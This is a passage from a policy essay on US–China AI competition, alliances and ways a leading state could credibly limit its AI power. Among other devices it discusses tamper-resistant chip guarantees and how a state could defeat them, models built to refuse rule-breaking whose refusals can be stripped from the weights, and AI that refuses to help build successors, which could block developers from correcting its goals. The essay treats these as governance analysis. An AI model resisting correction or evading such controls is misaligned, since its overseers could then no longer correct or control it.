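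The plan led to the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data centers, models and applications. According to GPPi, at least 51 percent of the hardware's value should come from the United States, and the models should come from American-owned and American-controlled companies. The packages cannot include Chinese open-weight models. A foreign "national champion", such as the French company Mistral, can be a component's lead supplier only by exception and only in its home country. By July 2026 the Commerce Department had received 78 applications. It can choose among them largely as it likes, so a partner gets no right to continued supply.

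Kratsios told governments at the summit in New Delhi that the United States was not trying to lock them into its suppliers. American companies would build the infrastructure, he said, and "it's yours." If the companies do transfer ownership, the United States will lose some of its power over the buyer, because it would struggle to take back a data center in India. It could still refuse to sell replacement chips or newer models.

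China's open-weight models are a stronger example of the same thing. Once a company in Brazil has downloaded one, Beijing cannot take it away. This is a real loss of control, although the developers probably release their models to win users rather than to reassure foreign governments. The loss is also limited to models already released. According to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina, 2026), Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to some of China's leading models.

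China also sponsors the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish it, according to *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Qi and Yin describe the organization's purpose as international cooperation and governance that keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. China is separately offering developing countries 5,000 places in training programs and seminars over five years. These benefit the members, but nothing in the stated aims would prevent China from building or using a particular system.

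### Demands for loyalty

Pax Silica, the American coalition on AI supply chains, had 24 member countries by mid-2026, along with the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The coalition's founding declaration, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, affirms a shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security. Critics call the coalition non-binding, unfocused and centered on the United States, but Bean thinks it is the best group available for the purpose.

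On November 15, 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a more detailed text, the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the partners as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The ten countries agreed to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, protect them from hostile control and set up five working groups. The State Department acknowledged unusually clearly that the leader needs other countries to follow it, saying that no country could secure these technologies and infrastructure alone.

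The signatories also recognized the importance of addressing economic coercion and of mutually beneficial access to new technologies. A partner could quote these passages the next time Washington threatened to withhold chips, but it could not enforce them in court. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle". That describes the membership fairly, though excluding other countries need not by itself bother the signatories.

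The State Department had drafted a blunter message that summer to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI cooperation, Martina reported for Reuters in August. Under the draft letter, countries that also joined Beijing's competing framework would lose their place in Pax Silica, which the letter called "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment." Kazakhstan, which has minerals the United States wants, was the only country known to have joined both. Reuters could not determine when the department would send the letter or whether it would change the text first.

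Under the draft, partners would commit to a coalition that does not legally commit the United States to anything. In return they would mainly get access to shared investment opportunities, rather than some American restraint, as in Ikenberry's bargain. The political scientist Ian Bremmer considers Pax Silica good and overdue but doubts that governments should be pushed to choose. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), he asks whether they want to bet on Trump's policies "when you know that they might not have staying power". A binding American promise would help with this problem.

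### Talks about limits

The American government has been clearest in opposing central control. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios said in New Delhi in February 2026. He argued that rules should be local and that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" would hold back competition. Yet the United States also signed the summit's Delhi Declaration, along with China and the European Union, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. It had refused to sign the statement from the previous year's Paris summit. A summit declaration creates no legal duties, so the United States could sign it and still reject global governance.

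The talks between Trump and Xi come closer to the shared-disaster motive. After their September 2026 summit, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI under human control.

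The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This would restrict the two governments' own conduct more than anything else they have announced, but Voice of America noted that no written statement after the talks included it. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed a joint declaration in Shenzhen on November 19, but it did not mention AI. The text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. In it, the three leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

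An incident channel is still worth having because each government could learn from the other's accidents before its own laboratories repeated them, but it does not stop either government from training a more powerful model.

### Limits that companies have proposed

The heads of the leading American companies have gone further than their government. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards.

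AI companies have a motive to bind themselves that a state lacks, because the US government can impose the same rule on all their American competitors. A company that would lose customers by slowing down alone may be glad to slow down if its competitors do too. But an American law would not cover Chinese companies. A required wait of 60 to 90 days for new models could use up most of a three-month lead over them, or about a third of a seven-month lead. The loss would probably be smaller, since researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

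David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning the companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. Kratsios had already objected in New Delhi that a focus on safety "entrenches incumbents". The objection is strongest against testing and paperwork, which cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. It is weaker against the waiting period, which would apply to whichever company had just built a much stronger model. Still, if every company has to wait, the one in front is harder to overtake, so the rule could protect Anthropic even if Amodei proposed it out of fear.

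Voluntary restraint would be better evidence of that fear if it required a greater sacrifice. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. In its proposal, OpenAI suggested measuring a model's ability by how well the model predicts text, but Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that companies could easily game this measure. A company could then appear to stay under the limit while its models kept getting more capable.

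### What a leader would have to believe

The best argument that the United States has a motive to accept limits starts from its small lead over China. If the US government expects China to match any dangerous capability within months, and expects a disaster there to reach American territory, it needs Chinese restraint and has to offer some of its own to get it. If it also thinks China might take the lead by 2030, the same rules would protect it later. The argument depends mostly on believing that a disaster is likely and would spread beyond one country. Uncertainty about who will lead adds to the motive, but it would not be enough for a government that thought its chances of winning were very good.

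The best case against the motive requires the US government to believe that AI research will keep accelerating, and faster in the United States than in China. By accepting a limit now, it would then give up the period in which its lead grows most, and partners would have to accept worse terms later. The government would also have to believe that its companies can keep their systems under control at that speed. This second belief is the weak part of the case, because the faster AI improves itself, the less time anyone has to notice a mistake.

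American conduct through November 2026 mostly fits the case against such a motive. The government has tried to tie suppliers and customers to itself, has kept its discretion over what they receive, and has accepted no limit on American models in any agreement with China. Whatever it believes about accidents, it has a fairly strong motive to promise its partners reliable access, but it has not done that either.

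## Whether rules could outlast a decisive gap

Suppose the United States accepted limits on its AI and its lead then grew. In the two-period calculation, the leader receives *b* under the rules. If it left, it would take *p2* and pay the enforcement cost *c*, so it stays only if

exit cost ≥ p2 − c − b.

With the earlier figures for a growing leader (*p2* = 0.9, *c* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.6), the exit cost has to be at least 0.25, a quarter of everything the leader and the other states divide in that period.

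As its lead grows, the leader can take a larger share and coerce others more easily, so it gains more by leaving the agreement. It also loses less, since other states would punish it mostly by withholding things such as trade, bases and chipmaking machines, and a leader with very capable AI may learn to do without them. If AI also made the total to be divided ten times as large, the gain from leaving would grow tenfold, while a fine set in dollars would stay the same.

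Partners who foresee this will concede less when they sign. The growing leader in the earlier example wanted at least 0.745, and the weaker states would concede up to 0.795, but only if they were sure it would keep the rules. If they saw an even chance of that, they would concede only about 0.76. If they put the chance below about a third, they would offer less than the leader's minimum. The deal would then fail even if the leader intended to keep its word, so an honest leader has good reason to give something up to convince its partners.

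### Whether AI could give one state lasting dominance

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that a lead in AI would become decisive. A state with a *second-strike capability* can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that this capability will probably survive advances in AI. If so, even a far more advanced state would have limited power to coerce Russia or China on matters they consider vital.

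To disarm such a rival, an attacker would have to destroy its weapons, disable the networks that command them or shoot down the missiles it launched in reply. Submarines are especially hard to find because seawater blocks radar, and one that escaped could carry as many as 200 warheads. The rival can also use decoys and jam sensors. British submarines carry a sealed letter that may tell the commander to retaliate if the government has been destroyed. The attacker could not rehearse the attack, so a president would have to risk American cities on an untested claim that an AI system had found every weapon.

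Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that these obstacles are mostly a matter of cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the leading country by the mid-2030s. That country could then afford radar satellites that detect submarines' wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. But the example assumes that interceptors become a hundred times cheaper, and the tenfold cut Pimpale forecasts would only make an interceptor as cheap as a missile.

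Speed may matter more than cost. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). A country that needs a decade to replace a submarine could fall behind a rival using AI to speed up its research. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy accepted that very fast progress could leave a state vulnerable for a time. The danger would be greatest if the leader got better at analyzing intelligence it already collected, because nobody else would see the change. He still expected testing, military doctrine and bureaucracy to slow the leader down.

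Other experts also doubt that decisive dominance is feasible. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, report that forthcoming work by Coates finds it unlikely on technical grounds. They also cite a RAND publication, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), as arguing that a state would have to meet many demanding conditions to escape retaliation. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the first state to control artificial general intelligence dominates everywhere and faces no credible second strike. Its conclusion that waiting brings no safety depends on that assumption.

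A leader might also become dominant without attacking anyone. *How to make the future better* describes a country that uses a temporary technological lead to claim the solar system's unowned resources, including perhaps a billion times the solar energy that reaches Earth. That country could then outgrow every rival. This scenario is far more speculative than missile defense, but a nuclear arsenal would not obviously prevent it.

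Lasting dominance over a nuclear-armed rival seems unlikely unless AI progress is very fast, but rules could fail well before a leader becomes that dominant. Nuclear weapons help protect a state's survival, but they do little for its terms of trade or its access to AI, and most of the countries that depend on American chips and models have no nuclear weapons.

### Promising not to use the advantage

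Patell and Guest study a narrower promise than Ikenberry's. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. They want this promise for American security, because an adversary that expected to be trampled might attack while it still could. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that states would launch cyberattacks or even physical strikes on a rival's AI facilities for this reason. Researchers at RAND consider a preventive war much less likely. But if the danger is real, even a leader that expects to grow stronger has a motive to bind itself.

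Such a leader faces two problems in getting others to believe it. Patell and Guest call one the *power-shift problem*. Good behavior while other states can still resist is weak evidence of how the leader will behave once they can't. The other is the *type-shift problem*. Even if the current government is restrained, its successor may not be, and power may change the aims of the people who hold it.

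In Patell and Guest's model, a leader cannot prove its good intentions through *sunk costs*, which it bears at the start, or *installment costs*, which it bears over time whatever it does. An aggressive leader will match any such sacrifice that a restrained one is willing to make. Suppose a leader would lose 10 in a preventive war, and dominance would be worth 50 to an aggressive leader but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained leader would sacrifice up to 10 to avoid the war, while the aggressive leader would sacrifice up to 60, since it would also keep its chance of dominance.

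A penalty imposed only if the leader breaks its promise can work better. In this example the penalty would have to be at least 50. It would not reveal which kind of leader the United States had, but both kinds would then show restraint. Damage to reputation is one such penalty, but Patell and Guest doubt that it would be large enough. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments can punish a leader only while it still needs them. Glaser's objection that reputational harm does not grow with the stakes is strongest here.

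In principle, a deposit that the leader forfeits by breaking its promise is better, because the penalty doesn't depend on voters' opinions or the leader's need for trading partners. The deposit would still have to be worth more to the leader than dominance. Patell and Guest's strongest option is a *foreclosure guarantee*, a measure that makes trampling impossible or extremely difficult, so that the leader doesn't have to prove it has no wish to trample.

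In the hardest case, adversaries are confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it. Patell and Guest think a credible promise would then be difficult, though perhaps achievable with a large policy effort and technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about realistic conditions, in which adversaries doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would use it. Adversaries might also expect to catch up, in which case the promise would only have to last until then.

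Reassurance that works while the advantage is uncertain can fail as the gap opens. Suppose an adversary thinks being trampled would be 25 times as bad as fighting a preventive war, so it will attack if it puts the chance of being trampled above 4 percent. If it sees a 20 percent chance that the United States gains the advantage and a 25 percent chance that the United States would then use it, the combined chance is 5 percent. Measures that halved the 25 percent chance would reduce the combined chance to 2.5 percent and prevent the war. But if the advantage later became certain, the same measures would leave the chance at 12.5 percent, above the threshold for attack, although by then the adversary may be too weak to attack.

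For the near term, Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures, including regular diplomacy, officials with a record of restraint and closer congressional oversight of secret weapons and military action. The details would matter. For example, a 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not apply to an attack by AI-controlled weapons that involved no soldiers and was over in an hour.

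### Deposits, model rules and locked chips

A deposit needs a custodian the leader does not control and an asset that will still be valuable after AI has transformed the economy. Money is a poor choice, because a very large sum today might be trivial by then, and the leader could wait to get it back before breaking its promise. Patell and Guest prefer computer chips. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. The United States would never need to take the chips home, so it would have no return date to wait for. To rescue them, it would have to strike the host and the victim of the breach at the same time. But the host would have to dare to destroy the property of the most powerful state in the world, and the United States would have to trust it not to do so by mistake.

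The government could also have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their *model specifications*, the documents that set out how a model should behave. This would be a guarantee only if models reliably refused to violate it, even when the US government ordered them to. Developers cannot yet ensure that, and anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can easily remove its refusals. A model that refused to plan an attack might still help invent a sensor that made one possible. Without better technical control, such a rule is mainly a public statement, and deleting it would be somewhat embarrassing.

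Rules are harder to preserve when AI models help build their successors. For a rule to last, each model would have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked it. Patell and Guest warn that this could stop developers from correcting a model's goals, which they may need to do to prevent accidents.

Rules built into chips would be harder to delete. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a second processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case, to check what the chip is doing. The processor could, for example, block the training of a very large model that had not passed safety tests. It would accept new rules only if all or most of the participating governments had signed them cryptographically, so no government could rewrite them alone. A country that makes its own chips could still escape the rules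 by producing chips without the second processor, but this would take time and give the others some warning.

This requires a design that rival governments trust, supervision of the factories, and a way to deal with the ordinary chips that already exist. The technology could take several years to develop. A chip also cannot easily detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is carrying packages or bombs. Aarne and Petrie's most worrying case is a state that secretly defeats the protection on many chips and then refuses to sign any change to the rules. Everyone else would still be bound, which would be worse for them than having no agreement.

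All of these devices depend on verification. Adversaries would need to know that the AI systems they can see are safe and that there are no others. The leader will resist inspection of its known systems if inspectors might learn how to build them. To rule out hidden systems, inspectors would have to track large numbers of chips across the country, including those in military facilities.

Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished chip in a thousand very thoroughly. If a state had tampered with 1,000 chips, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. But a state that wanted only to copy a powerful model out of the protected system might need to tamper with just one chip, which this test would miss 999 times out of 1,000. So Aarne and Petrie also suggest other safeguards, such as tracking chips and relying on national intelligence agencies to look for cheating.

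### Sharing the capability

A leader could share its advantage instead of promising not to use it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that it could put its best models on other countries' protected chips, where those countries could use the models privately but not copy them, and the leader could not take them back. Alternatively, states could develop advanced AI only through a joint project. In support of joint control, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* argues that any one democracy might become authoritarian, but several are unlikely to do so together. This argument answers the type-shift problem fairly well.

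Shared access fails if the leader keeps the next model for itself, or has enough extra chips to run far more copies. Joint ownership fails if one member can finish the work alone, as Britain discovered when the United States ended their atomic partnership. Getting the leader to agree is the greater difficulty. Pimpale argues that a leader has no incentive to sign a treaty from which only the state behind it would gain, but that is too strong if the alternative is sabotage or war. Making rivals doubt their nuclear forces is also risky. Horowitz (2026) expects states with less confidence in their second strike to be more likely to use AI in ways that could make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

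Aarne and Petrie expect that a leader would rather promise to respect other states' sovereignty than limit its lead. States that are behind would want the lead itself limited, since a promise about today's weapons may not cover what the leader invents later. Aarne and Petrie think these states may prefer to press for this limit early, while they still have military and economic leverage.

### When a limit on AI should end

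An agreement to limit AI also needs terms for ending it. In a July 2026 paper, Finke imagines an agreement in which China and the members of NATO cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. No party can switch off another's chips, so the main reason to comply is reputation. Finke looked at earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found none with criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mostly cover what happens when one state wants to leave.

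Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could also leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

The four-month notice period matches the shortest time yet taken to build a frontier data center, because Finke is mainly worried about a country outside the agreement catching up. The notice would give members time to stay ahead of that country, but it would do much less to protect them from a leading member, since a rival seven months behind could not close the gap in four months. "Extraordinary events" is also a loose condition for withdrawal. The United States used a clause with this wording to leave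 the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

Easy exit makes a state more willing to sign but gives it less reason to stay. Finke accepts some of this risk because states that give up too much sovereignty are more likely to break the agreement. The five-year limit could be a bigger problem. Companies that expected the cap to end could spend the last year preparing to race, and the leader might be far stronger at the renewal talks than when it signed. The members could keep the cap in force until they agreed on a replacement, as Intelsat did with its interim terms. To escape the cap, the leader would then have to leave openly instead of waiting for the agreement to expire.

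### Institutions that AI could make permanent

AI might also make institutions far more durable. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that an institution run by advanced AI could pursue fixed goals for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself.

MacAskill describes how this might work in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*. Governments would write a constitution, train an AI to understand it and want to enforce it, and give that AI the power to do so. They would store copies of the AI in several places in case someone destroyed one. As the working systems learned and changed, the original AI would check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to letting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton decide what the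 US Constitution means.

Such an institution would solve the type-shift problem, because a new president could not reinterpret the rules or refuse to appoint the judges. It could also restrain a leader that no longer needed anyone else. But the leader would have to hand over the power to enforce the rules before its advantage became decisive, because nobody could force it to afterward. Governments would also need reliable control over AI goals, which developers still lack, and confidence that the first version was right.

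The same methods could preserve bad rules, or the rules of whoever was in power. If the governments at Bretton Woods had been able to create an institution like this, it might still be selling gold at $35 an ounce. MacAskill would rather lock in a process for making decisions, with room to experiment, than any particular outcome. Someone would still have to choose who takes part, and a permanent choice in 1944 would have left out most of Africa, which was still under colonial rule.
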